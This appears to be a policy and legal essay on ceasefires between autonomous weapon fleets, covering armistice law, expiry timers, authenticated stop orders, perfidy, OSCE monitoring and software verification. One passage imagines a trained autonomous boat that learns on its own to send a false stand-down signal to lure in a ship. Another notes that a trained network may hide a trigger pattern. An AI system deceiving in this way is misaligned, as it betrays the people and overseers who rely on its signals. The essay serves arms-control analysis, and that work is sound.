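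One possible compromise is for A to keep the software on its own premises while C's experts submit altered recordings for replay and learn only whether the vehicle would have launched. C would have to choose the replays, since A could otherwise show it only flattering results. A would want to limit their number, because with enough results C could work out what makes the vehicles fire. Both would also need some assurance that the software tested was the version used at sea. Deeks doesn't go into this kind of detail, and no established procedure between states provides for such an arrangement.

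Under ICAO's rules for civil air accidents, the state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. The investigation is meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, which gives people more reason to cooperate. A similar arrangement for autonomous weapons could let the victim's experts attend the replays and ask for altered ones. But ICAO's rules don't cover military aircraft, and even for airliners they work badly when the state holding the evidence shot the plane down.

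In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders and hid them. ICAO's investigators received the tapes only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. When Iranian forces shot down Flight PS752 in 2020, Iran led the inquiry and eventually sent the recorders to France for analysis. The recorders held evidence about the airliner, but Iran controlled the evidence of why the missile battery fired, which was in the battery's records and its operators' testimony. Investigators of an autonomous weapon would have the same problem unless its owner had agreed beforehand to disclose the weapon's records.

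Investigating the cause would also be slow. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of AI misbehaviour in particular training runs, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. A government deciding whether to retaliate may have only days, so the accused state would do better to hand over the raw logs in the first few hours than to wait until it can explain everything.

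## What does a ceasefire require of weapons that act without further orders?

Handing over records quickly may keep a government from retaliating after a single shot. A ceasefire between states already at war is harder, because all their weapons must stop at about the same time. A ceasefire is partly an agreement between enemies and partly an order that each side gives to its own forces. It works only if those forces receive the order and obey it. The law, most of which dates from 1907, rests on the assumption that they can.

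### The law of armistice

The Hague Regulations, annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), deal with ceasefires in six short articles under the name of armistice.

- **Article 36.** An armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If the parties set no end date, either may resume fighting at any time, provided it gives the enemy the agreed warning.
- **Article 37.** A general armistice covers the belligerents' forces everywhere. A local one covers only some of them, within a fixed radius.
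- **Article 38.** The parties must notify the authorities and the troops "officially and in good time". Fighting stops immediately after the notification or on a fixed date.
- **Article 39.** The parties settle what contact there may be with civilians in the theatre of war.
- **Article 40.** A serious violation by one party entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to start fighting again at once.
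- **Article 41.** If private persons break the terms on their own initiative, the injured party may only demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation.

By its terms, the convention applies only in wars where every belligerent is a party to it, but the Nuremberg tribunal treated the Regulations as customary law.

Article 38 is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a submersible isn't one of "the troops" but does their job. If the halt begins with the notification, a navy whose submersible is out of contact could argue that the halt had not begun for that vessel, but a fixed date removes that argument.

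It is also uncertain how far Article 40 still applies. The article treats the war as interrupted, so a serious violation is enough to justify resuming it. Leys thinks that once hostilities have ceased, the law on resort to force governs any new clash, however recent the fighting. On his view, the injured state could return to war only if it suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. That rule suits a truce meant to last, but it seems too strict for a two-day pause to collect the wounded, when both sides expect to go on fighting.

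### The party's violation, or something less?

Suppose one of State B's underwater vehicles never receives the order to stop and sinks one of State A's minesweepers two days into a ceasefire. State B says truthfully that nobody intended the sinking.

The wording of the Regulations supports treating this as B's own violation. Article 41 covers private persons. A navy's vehicle is not a private person, and on a plain reading a sailor who fires without orders is not one either. Article 3 of the convention makes a belligerent responsible for all acts of "persons forming part of its armed forces". B might object that a vehicle is not a person either, but people in its navy launched the vehicle and failed to recall it. B also chose to send out a weapon that it might be unable to stop, and it would have less reason to fit a timer if the law excused the result.

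The argument for the lesser remedy is that Article 41 is meant to stop a truce from collapsing over violence that no government chose. Leys similarly proposes that low-level attacks by autonomous weapons should not count as armed attacks when no human was closely involved. The owner would be responsible, but the victim could not use force in self-defence. He compares these attacks to local border clashes between small infantry units, which a claims commission for Ethiopia and Eritrea held in 2005 were not armed attacks, even if people died. He finds the proposal plausible and likely to reduce escalation, though the commission's decision has its critics.

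But punishment under Article 41 requires an offender. A government that punishes someone for breaking the truce suffers politically at home and shows that it disowns the act. B can't court-martial a submersible, and it would lose little by scrapping one. B could still pay compensation, and it could take every vehicle of the same model out of service, which would be a greater loss than scrapping one.

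The first reading is better law and less dangerous than it looks. Article 40 applies only to serious violations, a term the Regulations leave undefined, and it allows an immediate return to fighting only in urgent cases. A vehicle that has fired its last torpedo and is back under control creates no urgency, though fifty others still out of contact might. The parties could also agree in advance that an unintended engagement leads first to compensation and the withdrawal of that model of vehicle.

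### New Orleans

Leys uses the name "Battle of New Orleans" problem for the danger that a weapon will fight on after a halt. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, British troops attacked Andrew Jackson's army at New Orleans.

Leys describes the Battle of New Orleans as a clash in peacetime, and so does the introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*. But the treaty's text, printed on the same page, ends hostilities only when both sides have ratified it. They exchanged ratifications on 17 February, after the battle, according to the National Park Service, so the armies at New Orleans were still at war and had not broken any promise.

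The treaty's second article is a more useful example than the battle because it allowed for the time orders took to arrive. Each government had to send out orders to stop as soon as the ratifications were complete, but some ships would not receive them for months. The negotiators therefore set a grace period for each region, and any ship captured after it ended had to be returned. The period was 12 days off most of the North American coast, 30 days in the rest of the North Atlantic, 60 in much of the South Atlantic and 120 in the most distant waters.

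Even that was not long enough to prevent every clash. On 30 June 1815 the American sloop *Peacock* met a British East India Company brig, the *Nautilus*, in the Sunda Strait. The British commander said that the war was over. The American captain suspected a trick and told him to lower his flag. When he refused, the *Peacock* opened fire and killed several people. The American captain had received the news, but from an enemy, and he had no way to check it.

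Leys's modern example is the American CAPTOR, a naval mine that detects and classifies submarines and releases a torpedo at them. If such a weapon lost contact before a ceasefire, it would be hard to recall, and it might attack the next enemy warship it detected as if the war were still going on. Militaries want autonomy largely because they expect to lose contact with their weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called CODE so that groups of drones could work together where an enemy had cut their satellite links.

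### Weapons that outlast their orders

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) addressed part of this problem. Under it, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. Each mechanism is triggered by something that happens to the weapon, so nobody has to send it a message.

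The convention also requires a state that stops watching its anchored mines to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. At the end of the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines and must tell the enemy where it laid any off the enemy's coast.

These rules cover only mines that explode on contact, so the text does not cover a CAPTOR. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since it was signed, but it has influenced customary law.

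*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets maximum failure rates for the mechanisms that disable anti-personnel mines. It has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas.

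In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than 10 may still work after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail 1 time in 100 and still meet the standard, because 1 per cent of 10 per cent is one in 1,000. A fault that disables both mechanisms at once would invalidate this calculation.

These limits would be much too loose for a ceasefire between autonomous fleets, because people can't fence off a vehicle that searches for targets as they can a minefield. The risk also grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose 200 vehicles are out of contact and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing to stand down. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one vehicle fights on is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one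 in 20,000. A navy would need some 60,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence, so negotiators should plan for at least one vehicle to fight on.

The protocol may already cover a few drones. It defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near. That definition arguably fits a drone that lies beside a road and attacks the first truck to pass, but not a drone on patrol. The protocol also excludes anti-ship mines.

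### What a ceasefire could demand of the design

These precedents suggest several terms that a ceasefire could set for autonomous weapons.

The simplest mechanism is an expiry timer, which lets a vehicle hunt for targets only for a set time after its last confirmation that the war continues. Leys suggests 72 hours as an example, after which a submersible would fire only at an immediate threat. The length of the timer also determines how much notice the halt needs. With that timer, if both navies send their last confirmations at noon on Monday, every isolated vehicle whose timer works will have stopped hunting by noon on Thursday, and the ceasefire can begin then. With a 30-day timer, they would have to wait a month or have the ceasefire start later in the waters where those vehicles operate, as the negotiators did at Ghent.

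The military objection is that an enemy who knows the timer can jam the confirmations and sail past on the fourth day. Leys accepts this risk because, he argues, wrongly firing may break the law and escalate the conflict, while wrongly holding fire may lose the weapon's owner an opportunity. His argument is persuasive once a truce is close, but less so when a navy has lost its satellites and is relying on those vehicles to keep out an invasion fleet.

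His resting state also seems too permissive for a truce. A submersible that may fire at an immediate threat still has to judge what counts as one, and A's vehicles fired their warning shots because they treated jamming as hostile. Where there is nobody to protect, the vehicle could hold its fire. A crewed warship's close-in gun is different, because no captain would accept a ceasefire that left his ship unable to stop a missile.

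Geographic limits would keep vehicles out of agreed areas, or make them harmless if they strayed, as a moored mine is meant to become harmless when it breaks loose. They suit a local armistice particularly well. Commanders will object that a forbidden zone gives the enemy a safe place to regroup. Navigation is also difficult, because satellite signals don't reach vehicles under water and an enemy can jam or fake them above it. If a submerged vehicle's estimate of its position drifts by a mile a day, it could be ten miles over the line after ten days without detecting the error. The buffer zone has to be wide enough to allow for this.

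A stop order works faster than a timer, but the vehicle must be able to tell a real order from a fake. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War as an enemy trick. He stood down only in 1974, when his former commander gave him the order in person. For a machine, the equivalent is a digital signature, a number that the owner computes from the message with a secret key and the vehicle checks with the matching public key. The order should also carry a date or serial number, so that the vehicle can reject a copy that an enemy recorded and sent again in a later war.

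Leys proposes a "*jus ad bellum* switch", a signal that would tell a vehicle whether hostilities continue. He suggests sending it by very low frequency radio, which could reach submerged vehicles if the satellites were gone but carries very little data. That should be enough to authenticate the signal, since one common type of digital signature is 512 bits long and would take about ten seconds to send at 50 bits a second. The more serious objection is that anyone who steals the signing key can disarm the whole fleet. Leys answers that a military unable to secure its basic communications is unlikely to win anyway. The owner could also limit the damage by giving each group of vehicles a different key.

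An autonomous vehicle needs a default for when no order arrives, and the most cautious is to enter a safe state when it loses contact. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues*, a humanitarian organisation's recommendations for Ukraine's forces, advises that an autonomous system should automatically return to base, shut down or neutralise itself when it loses communication or control. Under its checklist, the crew activates these modes before launch. But both sides in Ukraine jam constantly, and if every drone shuts down when its link fails, jamming can stop one side's drones while the other side keeps fighting. The safe states also carry risks of their own, since a drone flying home across the front may look like an attacker and one that shuts down may fall into enemy hands.

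A military could avoid the jamming problem by switching this default on only for the truce, but the vehicles that need the new setting are already out of contact and can't receive it. The timer therefore has to be in place before the fighting starts, even if the stricter default is not.

Since some vehicles may still fail to stop, a ceasefire could also require the parties to warn each other about them, as the law on mines does. Amended Protocol II requires each party, after active hostilities end, to share its records of mines in areas it no longer controls, though it may withhold some of them while either side's forces are in the other's territory. A navy could similarly list the vehicles it can't reach, the areas they may be in and when each should expire. Admirals will dislike this because it reveals where they send their submersibles. But if a listed vehicle fired, a government that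 had warned its enemy about it could more credibly say it had not ordered the shot.

### White flags and surrender

Enemies must be able to talk to arrange any of this, and the Hague Regulations protect the person who carries the message. This person, called a *parlementaire*, has one side's authority to communicate with the other and advances under a white flag. Nobody may attack him or those accompanying him, who may include a trumpeter, bugler or drummer, a flag-bearer and an interpreter. The opposing commander need not always receive him and may take steps to stop him from gathering information.

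The text protects "a person", so a drone that delivers a message under a white flag probably lacks that protection. The side receiving it would also have reason to be suspicious, since the drone may be filming everything it passes. A human envoy who walks towards an autonomous gun is a more urgent problem. A sentry can hold his fire, send for an officer and wait, but the gun needs at least a rule against firing at a white flag and a way to alert somebody.

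Surrender raises the same difficulty with more lives at stake. The Regulations forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered after laying down his arms or becoming unable to defend himself. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, but remote operators were watching the video. Geneva Call recommends using uncrewed systems, where feasible, to pass on instructions for a safe surrender. Without an operator, software would have to interpret signs of surrender that vary from person to person, such as raised hands, a dropped rifle or a man waving his shirt.

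The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2015 that this failing matters less when there is little time between launch and impact, because the target then has hardly any chance to surrender. That reasoning would apply to a missile in its last seconds but not to a drone that circles a trench for an hour. Such a drone can also be set to accept a doubtful surrender when only the machine is at risk. Enemy soldiers might then pretend to surrender in order to capture drones, but that risk is worth accepting.

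An uncrewed vessel that surrenders has much weaker protection, because the rule on surrender protects people. The Regulations forbid destroying enemy property unless the war imperatively demands it, but a navy could usually argue that an armed vessel might fight again. The parties to a ceasefire could fill this gap by agreeing on a signal, such as surfacing with certain lights on, and promising not to attack any vessel that gives it.

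### A false stand-down

An enemy can also abuse an agreed signal. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. Pretending to surrender is one of the treaty's examples. Decoys, camouflage and other ruses remain lawful.

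An armed boat might drift with its engine off as if it had broken down, then fire on a patrol ship that comes to tow it away, killing two sailors. During a war this would probably be a lawful ruse, because the law gives a broken machine no special protection and the boat's owner promised nothing.

Now suppose the boat first transmits the agreed stand-down signal. The captain approaches because, under the ceasefire, he must not attack the boat and can expect it not to attack his ship. This looks like perfidy. Similarly, the US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare treated it as treacherous to broadcast to the enemy that an armistice had been agreed when it had not. If the boat had sunk an uncrewed vessel instead, Article 37 would not apply, because nobody was killed, injured or captured, but the attack would still violate the ceasefire.

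The remaining element is intent, which is easy to find if a commander ordered the false signal or a programmer wrote the trick into the code. It is much harder to find if the boat learned the trick by itself in training, because it earned points for hits and targets came closer after it transmitted the signal. In that case nobody in the navy meant to betray anyone, but on the counterfactual definition that Ward and colleagues apply to AI systems, the boat intended to lure the ship in, since it would not have signalled if the ship had been coming anyway.

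One could argue that the boat's purpose should count as the state's, because a state already answers for what its weapons do and could otherwise profit from treachery that its engineers never had to order. But perfidy that kills or wounds can be a war crime, and it would be unjust to convict an officer for a plan that existed only in a trained network. Article 37 was also written for people, who can honour or betray trust, so a court would almost certainly look for a human with the necessary intent.

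The victim would still have a remedy. Article 40 of the Hague Regulations applies to any serious violation and does not mention intent, so the boat's owner would be answerable for breaking the truce even if nobody was guilty of perfidy. The navy also could not reuse the excuse if it learned what the boat does and sent it out again unchanged, because its commanders would then have adopted the trick as their own.

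Engineers could prevent most of this by keeping the signal out of the trained system's control. A separate circuit would transmit it only while the weapons were physically disconnected, and reconnecting them would end the signal and delay firing long enough for a nearby ship to get away. The boat could still malfunction, but the trained system could not learn to send the signal while the weapons were connected.

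## How could a ceasefire between autonomous forces be verified?

Even if engineers keep the stand-down signal out of a trained system's control, the captain of an approaching ship has only his enemy's word for it and will want somebody to check. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Monitors can watch the front and report what they see, or inspectors can examine the weapons themselves. Ceasefire missions have watched fronts for decades, but no state has publicly let a rival inspect the software of its armed drones.

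### What monitors saw in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran the best-equipped ceasefire mission so far. From 2014 to 2022, its unarmed civilian monitors reported on the truce between Ukraine's government and Russian-backed forces in the east of the country. According to The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, the mission relied more heavily on remote sensors than any earlier ceasefire mission, using drones, fixed cameras, satellite images and microphones.

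At one time the OSCE had 25 cameras working along a contact line of nearly 500 kilometres, or about one every 20 kilometres. They were most useful after dark, when the monitors stopped patrolling for their own safety, and they recorded more than 279,900 violations. Drones could observe places patrols couldn't reach. *Analysis for Peace* reports that drones spotted Russian trucks entering rebel-held territory at night on dirt roads, far from the border crossings the monitors watched. They also found sophisticated jammers the truce didn't allow.

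Both sides interfered with the OSCE mission's drones in Ukraine. In one fortnight, the mission reported 33 cases of probable jamming and four of small-arms fire at its drones, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM’s freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). In April 2021, jamming of both GPS receivers kept one of its long-range drones on the ground for the first time since 2014. The mission also lost several expensive drones that crashed when jamming cut off control, according to Global Observatory (2021). People can also blind a camera with a lamp or a laser, though Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine* points out that the attempt is itself information.

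Jamming would do more damage to a truce between autonomous forces than to one between human forces. The interference that brings down a monitor's drone can also prevent a stop order from reaching an armed vehicle. Monitors would therefore have the poorest view of the areas where weapons were most likely to be acting on their own.

### From an explosion to an order

Much of what the mission published was counts of ceasefire violations. In its daily report of 21 December 2021, the OSCE (2021) recorded 354 violations in Donetsk region and 229 in Luhansk region, up from 43 and 1 respectively the day before. These figures don't show who started the fighting. Finding that out was not the mission's job, since its monitors reported facts and did not conduct investigations (OSCE, 2021). *Localized Ceasefires* describes the mission's ability to assign responsibility as constrained, and *Presence without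 Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) discusses the mandate under the heading of design flaws.

A stronger mandate would have helped only so far, because each step from an explosion to the person responsible for it needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence from outside | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| What exploded? | Sound, flash, fragments | Many explosions are too distant to classify |
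| Where did it come from? | Craters, microphones, radar tracks | A drone can circle for an hour or change course |
| Whose was it? | Launch site, wreckage, serial numbers | Both sides may use the same parts or captured drones |
| Did a person order it? | Radio traffic, speed of reaction | The order may have come hours earlier, or by cable |

The mission often had trouble with the first row. Of the 20 violations it recorded in Luhansk region on 21 July 2021, 19 were "undetermined explosions", according to Ukrinform's *OSCE spots almost 120 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine* (2021). For all of 2021, UATV gives a total of almost 94,000 violations. The monitors attributed 1,133 explosions, equal to about 1.2 per cent of that total, to rocket launchers, artillery, mortars or tanks. The type of weapon alone does not show which side fired, because both sides had all four types.

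A count of violations can even make the wrong side look like the aggressor. Suppose ten attack drones cross the line during a truce and the defenders fire 190 shots at them. A mission that counts every shot and every drone will report 200 violations, 95 per cent of them by the defenders. If the truce lets warships and bases keep their close-in guns switched on, most of those shots may not be violations. The Loop similarly criticises the Ukrainian mission, arguing that tracking every shot does little to show how much a violation matters.

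Outsiders will find it hardest to establish whether a human ordered an attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests two warning signs, a reaction that seems too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its owner could plausibly have operators for. Either sign would be a reason to investigate, but wouldn't prove that no human ordered the attack, since an operator may have approved all of it in advance.

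Radio silence is also weak evidence that a drone is autonomous. A drone that transmits nothing may be choosing its own targets, but a pilot may instead be flying it and watching its video through a fibre-optic cable, as with many drones now used in Ukraine.

### A front twice as long

Verifying a new ceasefire in Ukraine would depend even more on sensors. In January 2026, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) expected a contact line of more than 1,000 kilometres with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. Monitors would also have to watch areas behind the front, in the air and at sea. GCSP (2026) doubted that anyone could find enough monitors, and parts of the ground are heavily mined. The buffer zone would cover about 15,000 square kilometres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could cross it in nine minutes.

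That same month, governments supporting Ukraine met in Paris and backed a monitoring and verification mechanism that the United States would lead. All of these plans depend on a truce. In late November, Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* still listed Ukraine among the conflicts where autonomous weapons were causing alarm, which suggests that no such mission had begun work.

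The Easter truce of April 2025 shows what can happen without a neutral monitor. It was supposed to last 30 hours. Ukraine accused Russia of nearly 3,000 violations, Russia accused Ukraine of about 4,900, and there was no neutral count to check either figure against.

Truces that cover a smaller area are easier to monitor. The OSCE mission helped to arrange local truces so that crews could repair infrastructure, according to *Localized Ceasefires*. Two navies could similarly start with a truce around one gas platform, where monitors could cover the whole area and each side could list every vehicle it had there.

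### Sealing the record of an attack

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on disarmament, and the American physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that inspectors should look for the human order afterwards. They had in mind a treaty under which an accountable person must control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with an exception for close-in guns. Altmann describes the scheme in these steps:

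1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands that passed in each direction, and the names of the operator and the commander. The recording starts just before somebody selects the target and ends shortly after the order to attack. It goes into a "black box" that the owner keeps.
2. A second black box on the weapon records each launch or shot, with the time.
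3. Computers calculate a cryptographic hash of each record. A hash is a short string of characters that depends on every part of the original.
4. Both hashes go into "glass boxes", which inspectors may read. Immediately after the attack, the station also sends its hash to the weapon, which stores a copy. The station's time stamp has to be the earlier one. The copy on the weapon is evidence that the two were in contact.
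5. An international organisation collects the hashes, either on visits or over a secure connection. It doesn't see the records.
6. Some months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the full records of certain attacks. It picks them at random or because something looked suspicious. It then calculates the hashes again and compares them with the ones it collected.

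For a weapon that destroys itself when it attacks, the data go to the control station beforehand, and the station calculates both hashes.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses the Book of Genesis to illustrate hashing. A common hash function turns the book's 39,808 words into a string of 64 characters. Anybody with the same text gets the same string, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. An owner can therefore hand over the hash on the day of an attack without revealing anything useful, and can't quietly edit the record later. If the record is very short, the owner must add a secret random number to it before hashing. Otherwise, if a navy hashed only the hour at which its drones must stop, a rival could hash all 24 possibilities and see which one matched.

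The hash shows that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record was true. A government could seat an officer at a console, film his hands and let the drone choose its own targets. It could also leave an attack out altogether, and then there would be no hash to check. Outside monitors can catch some of these omissions, and their counts become much more useful when inspectors can compare them with the deposited hashes. If cameras record 40 attacks and the owner has deposited hashes for only 37, inspectors know that three are missing and roughly when they took place.

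The main drawback for a ceasefire is the delay. Altmann wants the records to stay secret until they no longer matter to the fighting, but two governments arguing over a sunken minesweeper can't wait a year. The hash still helps them, because if State B deposits it within the hour, B can take a week to decide what to disclose and State A will know that B hasn't rewritten the log in the meantime.

The other difficulty is that the scheme depends on recording a human operator, and a vehicle that may lawfully select its own targets has no operator's console or hands to film. Its black box could still store its sensor data, last orders and a hash of its software, which is most of what investigators need for a replay.

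Much of the technology exists. Armed forces routinely record their remote attacks, and hashing software is widely available. But the glass boxes don't exist, and when Altmann wrote in 2024, the scheme still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how a state might cheat.

### Inspecting part of a machine

Altmann thinks it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack by itself, because that depends on software that no air force wants to show inspectors. Mittelsteadt is more hopeful, arguing that inspectors don't have to read all of the software.

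His proposal divides a drone's systems into two kinds of zone. The owner opens the "verification zones" to inspectors and keeps the "quarantine zones" closed, and inspectors assume that anything closed may contain AI. If the rule is that only a person may order the drone to fire, the part that releases the weapon has to be open, but the fuel system can stay secret. Inspectors check the weapon-release part for AI and then trace where its instructions come from. The drone passes if they come from a human operator through other open parts, and fails if any come from a closed part, because AI might be sending them.

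The owner can make tracing easier by putting a checkpoint in front of the weapon, a short program that accepts instructions only from approved sources. The checkpoint could also accept only some instructions from a given source, for example letting a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the command to fire. Inspectors could then concentrate on the checkpoint's few pages of code.

The objection is that nobody builds drones like this. Mittelsteadt accepts that existing systems may be too interconnected to divide up, that checkpoints may slow a weapon down, and that revealing any code makes hacking easier. His zones are a design for future weapons and would be of little use to two navies that want a truce soon.

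Those navies could ask for a cruder arrangement. Under Nepal's 2006 peace agreement, the Maoist army locked its weapons in containers and kept the keys, while UN monitors watched the containers with cameras and an alarm. A navy could store its torpedoes ashore on the same terms and let its unarmed vehicles patrol. Monitors would not have to understand any software, and the owner could retrieve its weapons if the truce failed. But this works only for vehicles that have returned to port. It would also slow the owner's response to an attack, and both sides would have to accept that delay.

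### Replacing approved software

An inspection of software goes out of date almost at once, because a drone's control program is a file that can be replaced quickly. If the file is 500 megabytes and the maintenance port accepts 10 megabytes a second, a technician with a laptop can replace it in 50 seconds, and the drone will look the same afterwards. The owner could load the approved version before the inspectors arrive and a different one as soon as they leave. If a vehicle accepts updates by radio, the owner can do this without a technician.

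Inspectors can take a hash of the approved software and compare it on their next visit, but that shows only what is on the drone at that visit, so they also need a way to check between visits. All the methods below except attestation come from Mittelsteadt.

| Method | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated hashing of the software | Hash functions in everyday use | A device on the weapon that sends fresh hashes to a foreign observer |
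| Obfuscation, which scrambles code so that it runs but people can't read it | Techniques that took about a day to crack | A version strong enough to show to a rival |
| Looking for AI chips | Physical examination of circuit boards | An agreed way to recognise such chips |
| Measuring the radiation a computer gives off as it runs | Research that detected malware over 99 per cent of the time | A sensor that still works near radar and jammers |
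| Attestation | Use in laptops, phones and data centres | A chip that two enemies would both trust |

Searching for AI chips looks like the weakest method. Mittelsteadt concedes that ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and that this may be enough for a small drone. The method has also become less useful since 2021, because cheap processors now commonly have AI circuits built in.

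Attestation, in which a device produces cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, is the most developed of these methods. In a common form it works like this:

1. As the device starts up, each piece of software is hashed before it runs, and a protected chip stores the results.
2. The inspector sends the device a random number.
3. The chip combines this number with the stored hashes and signs them with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
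4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. A non-compliant drone could still relay the question to a compliant drone in the next hangar and send back that drone's reply, so inspectors would have to tie each chip to one airframe with a seal.

Attestation normally protects honest owners against hackers, but in a ceasefire the owner is the one who might cheat, and has months alone with the device. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone who has such a key can sign any hashes they choose. Military chips may be harder to open, but a state can also spend far more.

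Approved software can be dangerous even if nobody replaces it. A program may contain a condition that takes effect only after a certain date. A trained network may pass every test but behave differently when its input contains a pattern that its designers chose as a trigger. Legitimate repairs also complicate verification, because fixing a navigation fault changes the software's hash, just as adding a hidden attack program does. A truce would need a way to approve updates, or each side would have to stop repairing its vehicles' software.

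### What each side can afford to show

In 2025, Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford surveyed ways to verify agreements on AI. Two of the difficulties they discuss apply directly to a truce: the trade-off between transparency and security, and the problem of proving a negative.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that the trade-off helps explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but an inspection that reveals how to defeat a state's weapons can leave that state worse off than having no agreement. For some weapons, any inspection thorough enough to expose cheating would also reveal too much.

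The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors want to see. Firing rules reveal the most, an expiry timer reveals less, and a torpedo in a locked container reveals almost nothing. Negotiators would therefore do better to start with stored weapons, then move on to timers and forbidden areas, and ask for firing rules last, if at all.

Nuclear experts have worked on the same trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, American, Russian and international specialists designed equipment to examine plutonium from dismantled weapons. It would measure the secret properties internally and show inspectors only a green or red light. A similar device could check a drone's software against the approved hash and show only whether it matched. Each side would fear that the other had tampered with the device, so they might build twenty identical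 copies, choose one at random to use and let both sides take others apart.

Inspectors can prove a violation by finding a forbidden program, but they can't prove that a state has none, because one may be somewhere they didn't look. A state can delete the program from every declared drone and keep a copy on a memory stick, or keep a hundred undeclared drones in a barn. Attestation can't help with undeclared drones, because inspectors don't know to check them. The usual remedy is the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, supported by witnesses and satellite pictures, though satellites can show little of what is inside a barn.

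### Fifty drones out of a thousand

Inspectors who have to open machines will rarely have time for a whole fleet. Suppose State B declares 1,000 drones, A's inspectors choose 50 at random, and five of the 1,000 carry forbidden software. The inspectors miss the violation if all five are among the 950 they didn't choose. The chance of that is

950/1000 × 949/999 × 948/998 × 947/997 × 946/996 ≈ 0.77,

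which leaves about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 50 drones carry the software, the same calculation has 50 terms and comes to about 0.07, so the inspectors have a 93 per cent chance. The last column of the table assumes that an inspection recognises forbidden software only half the time.

| Violators among 1,000 drones | Chance of finding at least one | If inspections catch only half |
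|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 72% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |

Even with perfect inspections, A would have to open about 450 drones to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five violators.

Repeated inspections are more likely to find a violation. If inspectors draw a new sample of 50 drones every month and the same five drones stay in violation, the chance of catching at least one reaches about 95 per cent after a year. But a truce can collapse in a week, and B has no reason to leave the software in place while inspectors are on the base. Once the inspectors have named their 50 drones, nobody must touch them until the examination is over, because B could otherwise use the 50 seconds to change the software.

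Attestation would let A check all 1,000 declared drones within minutes. Inspectors would then open 50 of them only to see whether the chips were genuine. If B had tampered with five chips, the inspectors would again have a 23 per cent chance of finding one. Checking every drone would also produce false alarms. If each drone reports once a day and one report in 10,000 is wrong, A will receive about 36 false warnings a year, or one every ten days, and the truce would need a calm way to deal with them.

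Whether 23 per cent is good enough depends on what A fears. Mittelsteadt cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who thought verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Missing five drones might be acceptable by that standard, since they can't win a war, but they can kill enough people to end a truce. Sampling therefore protects reasonably well against preparations for a large surprise attack but very poorly against a few rogue machines, so timers and physical locks are needed for those.

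### Why missiles were easier to count

Inspecting a sample worked better in nuclear arms control because there were fewer and larger objects to check. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two governments exchanged lists, gave each missile an identifying number and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Each side could see silos, bombers on their airfields and submarines in port by satellite. A state would have had to hide factories, launchers and trained crews for years to exceed the limit by much.

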